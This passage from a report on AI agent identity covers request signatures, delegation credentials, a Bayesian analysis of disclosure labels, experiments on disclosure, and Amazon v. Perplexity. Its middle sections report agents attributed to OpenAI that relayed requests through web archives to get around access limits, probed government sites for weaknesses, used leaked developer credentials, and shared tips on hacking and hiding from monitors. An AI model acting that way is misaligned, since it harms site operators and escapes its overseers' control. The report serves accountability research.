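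Web Bot Auth does not provide such a chain. A request can have several signatures, but Meunier and Major stress that one signature covering another does not express delegation or consent, and they expect a separate specification to address this. The chain is most needed when the subagent belongs to a different company, because Tallis's records then contain only part of what happened.

NIST is still early in its work on these questions. Its request for advice on agent identity drew about 650 responses, Galluzzo said, and most respondents would rather adapt existing standards than invent new ones. NIST has started with basic requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them. Until websites and operators agree on such requirements, the maintainer can usually trace a signed query only to the company whose key signed it, and has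 to ask that company who else is behind the query.

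## What a recipient can and cannot conclude

Suppose the maintainer of the river data receives all three kinds of disclosure: the fuller label on the agent's email, a valid signature on its queries and a delegation credential from Keller. The table shows what she can learn from each about the six things she might want to know. "Established" means she can check the answer if she trusts whoever issued the key or credential. "Suggested" means she has some evidence for an answer but cannot check it, and "not addressed" means the disclosure contains no information about it.

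| Question | Self-declared label | Signed request | Delegation credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sender human? | Suggested. Few people pretend to be software, but anyone can write the sentence. | Suggested. Software holds the key, but a person may be steering it. | Suggested. The credential describes an agent, but Keller could present it himself. |
| Which operator runs it? | Suggested, if the label names one. Anyone can copy the name. | Established for the web domain, but only suggested for the company behind it. | Suggested. The description of the agent may name its operator. |
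| For whom does it act? | Suggested, if the label names somebody. | Not addressed. Tallis may use one key for all its clients. | Established, though Keller may prove that he is responsible without giving his name. |
| What has its principal authorised? | Not addressed. "For Martin Keller" sets no limits. | Not addressed. The protocol leaves authorisation out. | Established, unless Keller has since withdrawn his permission. |
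| What does it intend? | Not addressed, unless the label gives a purpose, which she cannot check. | Not addressed, unless Tallis signs a statement of purpose, which could still be false. | Suggested. Permissions rule out some actions but leave the agent to choose among the rest. |
| How likely is it to cause harm? | Not addressed. | Not addressed. A harmful request can have a valid signature. | Not addressed. An agent can do harm within its permissions. |

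"Established" assumes that several things have gone right. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a recipient can trust an agent's ID. For Tallis's agent they are:

1. Nobody changed the ID on its way to the maintainer.
2. Tallis created the ID, not somebody using its name.
3. The ID belongs to the agent that sent the request, and no other agent has borrowed it.
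4. The maintainer trusts Tallis.

Cryptography can help with the first three, but the fourth is up to her. Even all four together don't guarantee that the information is correct, because an honest operator can make mistakes. Chan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the published document that described it. A genuine ID that linked to that document could still have misinformed everyone who followed the link.

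### What disclosure suggests about harm

None of the three disclosures contains an answer to the last question, but the maintainer might learn something from a sender's choice to disclose at all. Careful operators have legal reasons to label their agents, while people who plan to cause trouble usually prefer to go unnoticed. If harmless agents disclose more often than harmful ones, disclosure is evidence that an agent is harmless. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new information, gives the strength of that evidence.

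Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI agents contact the maintainer 1,000 times, and 100 of these contacts are harmful, perhaps because they overload her server. The agents disclose what they are in 70 percent of the harmless contacts and 20 percent of the harmful ones.

| Agent contacts | Harmless | Harmful | Total | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 630 | 20 | 650 | 3.1 percent |
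| Undisclosed | 270 | 80 | 350 | 22.9 percent |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 percent |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for the disclosed contacts:

```
P(harmful | disclosed) = P(disclosed | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(disclosed)
                       = 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.65
                       = 0.031
```

The left side is the probability that a contact is harmful, given that the agent disclosed. On the right, 0.20 is the share of harmful contacts in which the agent disclosed, 0.10 is the share of all agent contacts that are harmful, and 0.65 is the share of all agent contacts in which the agent disclosed. Before looking for a label, the maintainer should estimate a 10 percent chance that a contact from an agent is harmful. Finding a label lowers that estimate to 3.1 percent, and finding none raises it to 22.9 percent.

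### Why labelled contacts can look riskier

The 22.9 percent figure is useful to her only if she already knows that an unlabelled contact came from an agent. Usually she doesn't, because people also contact her without labels. Suppose she also has 9,000 contacts from people, of which 1 percent, or 90, are harmful. Then 170 of her 9,350 unlabelled contacts, or 1.8 percent, are harmful.

Labelled contacts look riskier than unlabelled ones, at 3.1 percent against 1.8 percent, even though agents that disclose are safer than agents that do not. The recipient learns from the label that the sender is an agent, which raises the risk from the 1 percent for people to the 10 percent for agents overall. She also learns that the agent is one that discloses, which lowers the risk to 3.1 percent.

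If a recipient blocked every contact labelled as coming from an AI agent, she would turn away 630 harmless contacts to stop 20 harmful ones. The 80 harmful contacts from agents that disclosed nothing would still get through.

Wider compliance by honest operators would not solve this. If every harmless agent disclosed, every undisclosed agent contact would be harmful, but the maintainer would still receive those 80 contacts mixed in with 9,000 from people. Of her unlabelled contacts, 1.9 percent would be harmful, almost the same as before. A missing label is a useful warning only if she has some other way to tell agents from people.

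The comparison also depends on how many people contact her. With the same agents but fewer than about 3,300 human contacts, labelled contacts would be safer than unlabelled ones. A label could therefore look reassuring in the logs of a website that agents visit heavily and suspicious in an inbox where most mail comes from people, even if the agents behaved identically in both.

### When harmful agents copy the label

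A harmful sender can easily add a self-declared label, which takes only one sentence. If 80 percent of the harmful agents do so, 80 of the 710 disclosed contacts are harmful. That is 11.3 percent, slightly above the 10 percent for agents in general, so the label no longer indicates safety. The label is uninformative when harmful agents disclose as often as harmless ones, which in this example is 70 percent of the time.

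Harmful senders have more reason to copy the label if recipients reward it, for instance by answering labelled agents faster. A signature stops them from posing as Tallis, but they can still sign under their own domains. A signature becomes more useful to the maintainer once she has dealt with Tallis for a while and can judge it on its own record rather than on the average for all agents that disclose.

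Even then, a signature will not help her pick out the harmful requests among Tallis's. If Tallis's software signs everything, harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to have a signature, so by Bayes' rule the signature does not change the probability that a request is harmful. This matters most when an agent with an ordinary task and an honest operator starts to misbehave partway through.

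### The government websites

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published two reports on agents of this kind in September 2026. In the first, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, described agents that were looking up public data and tried to break into three data providers' websites when ordinary methods failed. The second, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), covers two further cases:

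- On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website while apparently looking up school statistics. They made one crude attempt to break in, which failed.
- On 28 May and 9 June, 899 requests for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 reached Library and Archives Canada. Thirteen of them were attempts to find or exploit weaknesses, and these apparently failed too.

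The requests in both cases came through Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive, which lets anyone ask it to save a page. An agent can use such a service as a relay:

1. The agent gives the archive the address of a page on the department's website.
2. The archive's server requests the page and saves a copy.
3. The department's server replies to the archive, so its logs show the archive's internet address.
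4. The agent reads the saved copy.

The department would therefore see a visit from a Portuguese archive, which has legitimate reasons to visit public websites. Agents made similar use of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web pages in its own browser. They may not have been trying to hide, since Cable and colleagues think they used the service to get around limits on their internet access. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* describes a similar case at a United Nations statistics site, where agents apparently used urlquery.net to make requests that they could not make directly. Whatever the motive, the recipient sees a visit from the intermediary service instead of the agent.

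The relays also made the investigation possible. Both services keep public records of the pages they fetch, so researchers could see months later what the agents had asked for. These records are incomplete, and Cable and colleagues could not rule out successful break-ins that left no trace in them.

### What pointed to OpenAI

More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education contained a tag that began with "oai". Software probably generated a new tag for each request, because in the example the researchers link to, the digits after "oai" give the time of the request to within half a minute. But any sender could have added the tag, so it is only a self-declared label, whether or not anyone meant it as one. The letters also stand for the Open Archives Initiative, whose standard many libraries use to share catalogue records, so alone they would be weak evidence in an archive's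 logs.

The content of the requests makes an innocent coincidence much less likely. Of the tagged requests, 99.6 percent combined search settings that fit one question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of search tasks from Google. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Cable and colleagues infer that the agents' task was to answer this question, not to hack anything. The match is strong evidence of the agents' task, but it doesn't identify their operator, because any company can test its agents on a public set of questions.

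The links the researchers drew to OpenAI ultimately depend on a statement by the company. In August and September, investigators found agents using a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

The public report on the wiki came out in early September. Cable and colleagues then linked two of the three websites in their first report (Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare) to the same group of agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not directly link the third, the University of New Mexico's digital library.

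According to *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* in Outlook India, OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had used US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data, but it was still investigating the Department of Education incident.

### What did not suffice

Cable and colleagues note that the Canadian requests involved tactics like those of agents they had already attributed to OpenAI: using the same archive, searching aggressively for obscure facts and trying to find weaknesses. They do not confidently attribute the requests to the company. Their caution is sensible because these clues are not independent. Another company's agent, with limited internet access and an equally obscure question, might well find the same archive and persist in the same way, so the three clues together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

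OpenAI's statement is compatible with its agents having made the 899 requests, but doesn't confirm that they did. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*, citing Reuters, reports that the company acknowledged only that its models had tried to reach public information on Canadian government sites.

Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe other investigators who used similar clues, searching other websites for text and usernames that had appeared on the wiki, or for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some traced requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The investigators disagreed about how many websites the agents had reached, and Reuters could not verify each claim.

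Names were even weaker evidence. One label in the United Nations case was "CHATGPTTEST1", which anyone could have typed. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that agents used the name "OpenAI Research" and a disposable email address when they tried to register for access to data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The bureau could at least have checked an address on OpenAI's own domain.

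Fortune (2026) reported that about half the agents' accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", even though the agents were exchanging tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. These names cast some doubt on the assumption that harmful agents rarely disclose their identity. An agent that drifts into misconduct during an ordinary task may not hide who runs it the way a criminal would.

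However, the wiki cannot supply a real figure to replace the invented 20 percent, partly because of how investigators find such agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who had his own AI agent search for the odd names the wiki agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. This method misses agents that don't leave recognisable names, so the agents it finds will seem more open about their identity than harmful agents really are.

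Transluce's relationship with OpenAI has also changed since September. The lab said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, that its staff would spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's safety evaluations. The two reports predate the announcement, but the arrangement is relevant when weighing anything Transluce later publishes about OpenAI.

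### What a signature would have shown

If the agents had visited the Department of Education's website directly and OpenAI's software had signed every request, the department could have confirmed on 17 June that the requests were signed with a key at OpenAI's web address, and contacted the company that day. An impostor who only added "oai" would have failed the check. In the Canadian case, a valid signature would have resolved Cable and colleagues' remaining doubt, but a missing one would not have ruled out OpenAI, because an operator may sign only some of its agents' requests.

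The relay would have defeated most of this. A signature on the agent's request to Arquivo.pt would cover the archive's address, not the department's. The archive's server makes a new request to the department, and if it copied the agent's signature, the check would fail because the addresses differ. The archive could sign its own requests, but then the department would learn only that the archive had visited. The department would have to ask the archive who had requested the page, and the archive could answer reliably only if it had kept the agent's signed request.

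A signature might also leave it unclear who gave the agent its task. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and gives the location of its public keys, but classes the agent as one that end users can control. A valid signature from that product could therefore come from a customer's task or from one of OpenAI's own tests. In the cases that OpenAI confirmed, the agents were in training or evaluation, so no customer was involved. If OpenAI signed its tests with a separate key, an agency would know that it need not look for a user.

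The department would still not have known what the agents were looking for, or that one request among 200,000 would be an attempt to break in. That request would have had a valid signature, like the others. The researchers, by contrast, could reconstruct the agents' goal in detail from the requests but could not prove who ran the agents.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguish checks on who an agent claims to be from tools that observe what it does once inside a network, and they recommend both. They also expect identity checks to help reveal an agent's intentions, which seems optimistic given the Department of Education case. Knowing that OpenAI ran the agents, or that their goal was to answer a question about school counsellors, would not have led the department to expect a break-in. The only warning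 was in the requests themselves, which were enormous in number and took an unusual form in the 40 seconds before the attempt.

A valid credential can still mislead a recipient about who is using it. Outlook India reports that, in the Census Bureau case, OpenAI's agents obtained public data with a developer's credentials that they had found online. Such credentials identify the developer, not OpenAI, so they fail the third of Chan and colleagues' conditions because the ID is genuine but belongs to somebody else. Tying the credential to a signing key would make it harder for others to use.

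The Canadian government's response depended little on who had sent the requests. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny, its cybersecurity agency said that public websites "routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests" and that it saw no sign of a compromise. The 13 attempts could do damage only if the archive's website had the weaknesses they targeted, and the people who run the website could check this more easily than anyone who could have labelled the requests.

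## How people and websites treat agents that identify themselves

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) report a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human employee, assigned at random. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the software and script were the same.

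The chatbot was calling on the company's behalf, so the result applies fairly directly to agents that contact strangers for somebody else. But many people want to end a sales call anyway, and the disclosure gives them a good chance to. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call and among customers who had used AI before. Companies in the EU can't delay the disclosure, because they have to make it at first contact. The effect may also have shrunk since 2019, since more people have now used AI. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud prevention firm SEON, which Biometric Update reported in November 2026, 68 percent said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week.

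In the other early experiment, almost 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Participants played against either a person or a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about which it was or lied.

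In a repeated game, bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, as long as the partners believed the bots were human. This advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot, and it did not return over many rounds even though the bot kept cooperating. The bots did not represent anyone, so refusing to cooperate with them did not deprive a person of money.

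### Trust in people who use AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total to measure how much people trust someone who admits to using AI, such as a professor who grades with it or an analyst who writes reports with it. In every experiment, participants put less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who did not. Disclosure lowered students' trust in the professor by 16 percent and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20 percent.

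Trust fell by about the same amount whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people with a favourable view of technology. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

These experiments measured trust in a human who had used AI, not trust in an agent. In the river example, they suggest that a label reading "an AI agent wrote this email for Martin Keller" may make the maintainer think less of Keller, perhaps because he didn't take the trouble to write himself. If the label names only the operator, Tallis Software, it can't affect her opinion of Keller, but she also doesn't know whose question she is answering.

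### Agents that act for somebody else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on delegation in which 3,552 people played two-player games about fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. In some games, ChatGPT made the decision for the other player, who still received the payoff. Participants who knew this behaved less fairly, trusted less and cooperated less, which hurt the player ChatGPT represented.

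Participants who were unsure whether a human or ChatGPT had made the decision did not react this way. This suggests that a general awareness of AI agents has much less effect than a label on a particular message. People were also more willing to let ChatGPT decide for them when the other player would not find out.

Agents that disclose they are AI can also get good results. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants in the AI group received 12 percent more job offers than those in the human group and were 17 percent more likely to stay in the job for a month. Both groups rated their interviews about equally, and 78 percent of applicants given a choice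 picked the AI. About 5 percent of applicants who reached the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI.

No group in the recruitment experiment spoke to an undisclosed AI, so the study can't isolate the effect of disclosure. It does show that a company can use a disclosed agent without most people refusing to deal with it. The most likely reason the results differ from those of the sales calls is that applicants wanted something from the conversation. The maintainer, unlike the applicants, gains little by answering Tallis's email. None of these experiments tested an unsolicited request for help, so we can only guess how many people in her position would stop replying.

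### Persuasion and accuracy

Disclosing that an AI wrote a message does not always make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the labels, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the messages were.

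In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. Half thought they were talking to a human expert. Their confidence in the belief fell about as much as that of the people who knew they were talking to an AI.

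An AI label can also make people more doubtful without helping them tell true claims from false ones. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. In the river example, the agent has found a real gap in the records. If the label makes the maintainer doubt this as much as she would doubt a mistaken report, it hasn't helped her judge the email.

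These results may be consistent because people rely on the label mainly when they have little other information. A headline has only a dozen words, while a policy message gives reasons that readers can weigh. People also have little information when they decide whether to trust a stranger or stay on the phone. This explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

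In a poll by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, 43 percent of respondents doubted that they could tell whether a request from an agent was legitimate. The poll measured their confidence, not their accuracy.

### Cloudflare's default for pages with advertising

Websites can apply a rule to every agent they recognise. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare changed the default settings for new websites on its network. The new defaults block AI agents and crawlers that collect training data from pages that carry advertising, but still allow crawlers that build search indexes.

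Cloudflare defines an agent here as automated behaviour that carries out a task for a person, usually in real time. The category includes ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and agents that operate a browser, such as Claude in Chrome. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement on a page shows the owner wants humans to see it. When an agent reads the page, the human may never look at it, whereas a search crawler can send visitors to the site.

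Website owners can change the setting, even on Cloudflare's free service. But many people never change a default, so an agent's access to a new website may depend on a choice the site's owner didn't consciously make. The river dataset has no advertising, so the default would not affect it. If Tallis's agent next looked for flood reports on a new local news site, it might well be turned away.

The rule works only on agents that Cloudflare recognises, so one that poses as a person's browser may still get in. Cloudflare generally advises most websites to admit agents it has verified, according to Biometric Update, but by default it blocks agents on pages that make money for new websites.

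### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that did not announce itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

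Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes at length, Amazon accuses Perplexity of falsely presenting the agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome, so that it "covertly poses as a human customer". Amazon also argues that criminals could hijack the agent and that the agent spoils the personalised shopping experience. Amazon's main claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It makes a similar claim under Californian law.

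The courts had made these decisions by the start of December 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court in California | Bars Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continues |
| March | Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states | Suspends the order during Perplexity's appeal |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancels the order, because Amazon is unlikely to win its hacking claims |
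| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Rejects Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban |
| Reported 1 December | District court | Dismisses part of Amazon's amended lawsuit and lets other claims proceed |

The district court found "strong evidence" that the agent had broken the hacking law (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). The judge ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, but gave it a week to appeal before the order took effect (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). On the day the ban was due to start, the Ninth Circuit temporarily allowed the agent to stay on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

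The August decision turned on how the assistant works:

1. The user asks it to find a product on Amazon.
2. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The assistant could not have accessed them in the legal sense because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion as quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of such browsers into criminals.

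The Ninth Circuit considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws. It did not hold that agents may conceal what they are, and it said that it was not setting up a general legal regime for agents. In a footnote, it added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the August ruling survived Amazon's challenge in September.

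The ruling would not directly protect Tallis, whose own servers send the agent's queries to websites. Ropes & Gray warn that this kind of design might lead to a different result. But for public data such as river levels, Tallis could rely on hiQ v. LinkedIn, an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit decided that collecting publicly available data is not unauthorised access.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the district judge had removed some claims but would let Amazon pursue those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. No court has yet made a final ruling on whether Perplexity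 had to identify its agent.

### Why an honest name can lead to a block

Perplexity may have used Chrome's name partly so that pages would display properly. Websites often withhold features from browsers whose names they do not recognise, and Educated Guesswork explains that this is why even Chrome's user-agent string contains the names of other browsers. But display problems can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon had expressly told Perplexity what it wanted.

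Advertising again helps explain the disagreement. Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore. The Indian Express quoted Perplexity as saying that its agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Perplexity presents this as an advantage for shoppers, but it could also reduce Amazon's advertising revenue.

Amazon uses its robots.txt file to tell many agents that identify themselves by name to stay off its site. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User in November 2025. By September 2026 the file barred 99 named crawlers and agents from the whole site, according to a count in Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. The file can't enforce these rules, but an operator that follows them loses access.

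Meta's shopping agent Muse was not on the list because Meta has not published a user-agent string for it. Meta told users that Muse's browsing would appear as their own activity. Amazon detected it anyway and began blocking it on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after its launch. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see people's passwords.

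Amazon says AI agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. In a statement quoted by Constantin, a spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which should treat restaurants the same way. This is a reasonable position for a shop, but it means that an operator who identifies an agent may have it refused.

### What an operator gains by concealing

Suppose Tallis earns €1 each time a website admits its agent. In this invented example, 40 percent of websites admit agents that identify themselves, and websites detect and block 10 percent of visits by agents that pose as ordinary browsers. Over 100 visits, Tallis would earn €40 if its agent identified itself and €90 if it posed as an ordinary browser.

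The general comparison is:

```
Disclose:  a × V
Conceal:   (1 − d) × V − d × F
```

Here `V` is what Tallis earns from a successful visit, `a` is the share of visits on which websites admit an agent that identifies itself, `d` is the share of concealed visits that websites detect, and `F` is the penalty for each detected visit. Changing these numbers changes which choice pays:

| Situation, over 100 visits | Admitted if disclosed | Detected if concealed | Penalty per detection | Disclosing earns | Concealing earns |
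|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites block most agents they recognise | 40% | 10% | None | €40 | €90 |
| Detection improves | 40% | 30% | None | €40 | €70 |
| Detection improves and brings a penalty | 40% | 30% | €2 | €40 | €10 |
| Websites admit nearly all disclosed agents | 95% | 10% | None | €95 | €90 |

If a detected agent loses only the visit, websites would have to catch more than 60 percent of concealed visits before disclosure paid better. With detection at 10 percent, a penalty would have to exceed €5, more than five times what Tallis earns from a visit. At 30 percent, it would have to exceed only €1. The effect of a penalty therefore depends heavily on detection, while giving disclosed agents access works even when websites are bad at detecting concealed ones.

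The same calculation applies to calls. Based on Luo and colleagues' figures, a chatbot that makes 100 sales without disclosure would make about 20 if it disclosed that it was a chatbot. In the EU, a company that skipped disclosure to make the other 80 sales would risk a fine. Tallis's unlabelled web queries carry no such risk under the European Commission's guidelines.

Some operators will disclose even when it costs them money, out of principle or because a customer insists. Others may lose customers by disclosing. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare argues in Biometric Update that if websites block agents that follow the rules, users will switch to agents that don't.

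### Guaranteed access and paid access

The proposed AI AGENT Act would make major platforms admit registered agents that identify themselves, removing the choice that Amazon defends. In the example, this would raise `a` close to 100 percent on those platforms, and Tallis would have little reason to hide. A platform that depends on advertising would still lose money on each agent's visit, so it would have an incentive to make official access slow or inconvenient.

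Payment could give websites less reason to refuse agents. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes x402, a protocol built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A website answers an agent's request with the code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent pays from a digital wallet and sends the request again. The website then earns money from a visitor that will never look at an advertisement. But Keller might have to pay for pages that he could read for free himself, so he would save money if his agent posed as him.

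In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen explain that Visa and Mastercard have each developed a scheme that uses signed requests to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. A shop that wants the sale has a reason to admit an approved agent, but the schemes don't require it to. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise developers to make their agents identify themselves, because the platform can then pass its terms on to the human user. The three lawyers think platforms may be more willing to accept agents that can show the user's consent, but warn that a platform may challenge an agent's access even when the user has authorised it.

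Registration and approval can exclude small developers, who may lack the staff and money for them. Srinivasan warns that a few identity providers could become a cartel that decides which agents may use the web. She wants simple registration and exemptions for small projects, and asks competition authorities to watch how platforms use the technology. If Keller ran a free agent on his own laptop, a rule without such exemptions would push him to conceal the agent or turn to a large operator.

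### Reputation and penalties

A good reputation can earn an agent access if websites remember how it behaved. This works best between parties that deal with each other often. Tallis's agent may visit the river dataset only once, so the maintainer would need to know how it had behaved elsewhere. Cloudflare can provide some of this information by giving agents verified status if they identify themselves securely, act as they claim to and commit no abuse. Srinivasan describes an alternative without a central company, in which an agent proves on every website that it controls the same digital wallet and could point to, for example, 10,000 transactions without a violation.

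Both approaches favour operators with a long record over new ones. A good reputation also doesn't help an agent with websites that refuse agents for commercial reasons. Amazon's objection to losing its personalised shopping pages, for example, would apply equally to an agent with a perfect record.

Penalties have to reach the agent's operator. Amazon's complaints about Muse concern Meta's conduct, but its terms of service are an agreement with the shopper, as Search Engine Journal points out. If Amazon closed a shopper's account, it would penalize someone who may not know how the agent identifies itself. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, has a related worry in his comments on McCarthy's article, that Amazon might pursue Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's computers.

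Contract claims can still be costly for a company that has agreed to the terms itself. After hiQ won its argument about hacking law, a district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

Srinivasan argues that signed requests would make penalties easier to impose. The Supreme Court has held that liability under the hacking law depends on whether a technical gate was open or closed. If a website admitted only agents with valid credentials, an operator that forged one or bypassed the check would leave clear evidence of having done so. She wrote this in January 2026, before the Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity was not the one accessing the site. Her argument is still useful against agents that run on an operator's own servers, as Tallis's does.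 For an assistant inside the user's browser, requiring credentials would provide better evidence of what happened, but the website would still have to show that the operator was responsible.

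## What risk communication requires and how much an identity label supplies

In *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argued for treating risk communication as a two-way exchange. Experts had previously thought of it as messages they sent to people who knew less than they did. The council considers the exchange successful if the people involved understand the issue better and are satisfied that they know as much as the available evidence allows. They do not have to agree with the sender, so if Tallis explains its agent's risks well and the maintainer then blocks the agent, the communication has still succeeded.

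The National Research Council advises writers of risk messages to start from the recipient's decisions. Organisations usually study a risk to decide what to do themselves, so their information may not help anyone else. Tallis might know the total load its agents place on the web, but the maintainer needs to know what could happen to her own site and what she can do about it.

### Stages of learning to communicate

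Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes how companies and public agencies tend to learn this. They go through seven stages, each time believing that one more step will be enough, and finally discover that they need all of them. He admits that this history is speculative. For Tallis, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What Tallis would do | Why it would not be enough |
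|---|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | Measure how often its agents overload websites, and tell nobody | If a site slows down, the earlier silence looks suspicious |
| Tell people the numbers | Publish an "overload rate" of 0.3 percent | Few maintainers know what Tallis counts as an overload |
| Explain the numbers | Define an overload and say how sure it is of the rate | The maintainer still has to decide whether the risk is worth taking |
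| Compare with familiar risks | Point out that search crawlers send more requests | Crawlers bring her visitors, and the agent does not |
| Show that it is a good deal | Describe what she gains from the agent's visit | She may gain nothing |
| Treat people well | Write politely and answer promptly | Good manners do not make up for missing facts |
| Make people partners | Ask how much traffic her server can take, and adjust the agent | This works only if Tallis has also done the rest |

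Tallis can write "I am an AI agent acting for Martin Keller" before it reaches the first stage, because the statement requires no information about the risk.

Comparing one risk with another is a common mistake in risk communication. Fischhoff cites a guide for chemical plant managers that repeatedly warns them that using its own table of risk comparisons could severely damage their credibility. People may sensibly refuse a small risk that brings no benefits even if they accept a large one that brings large benefits.

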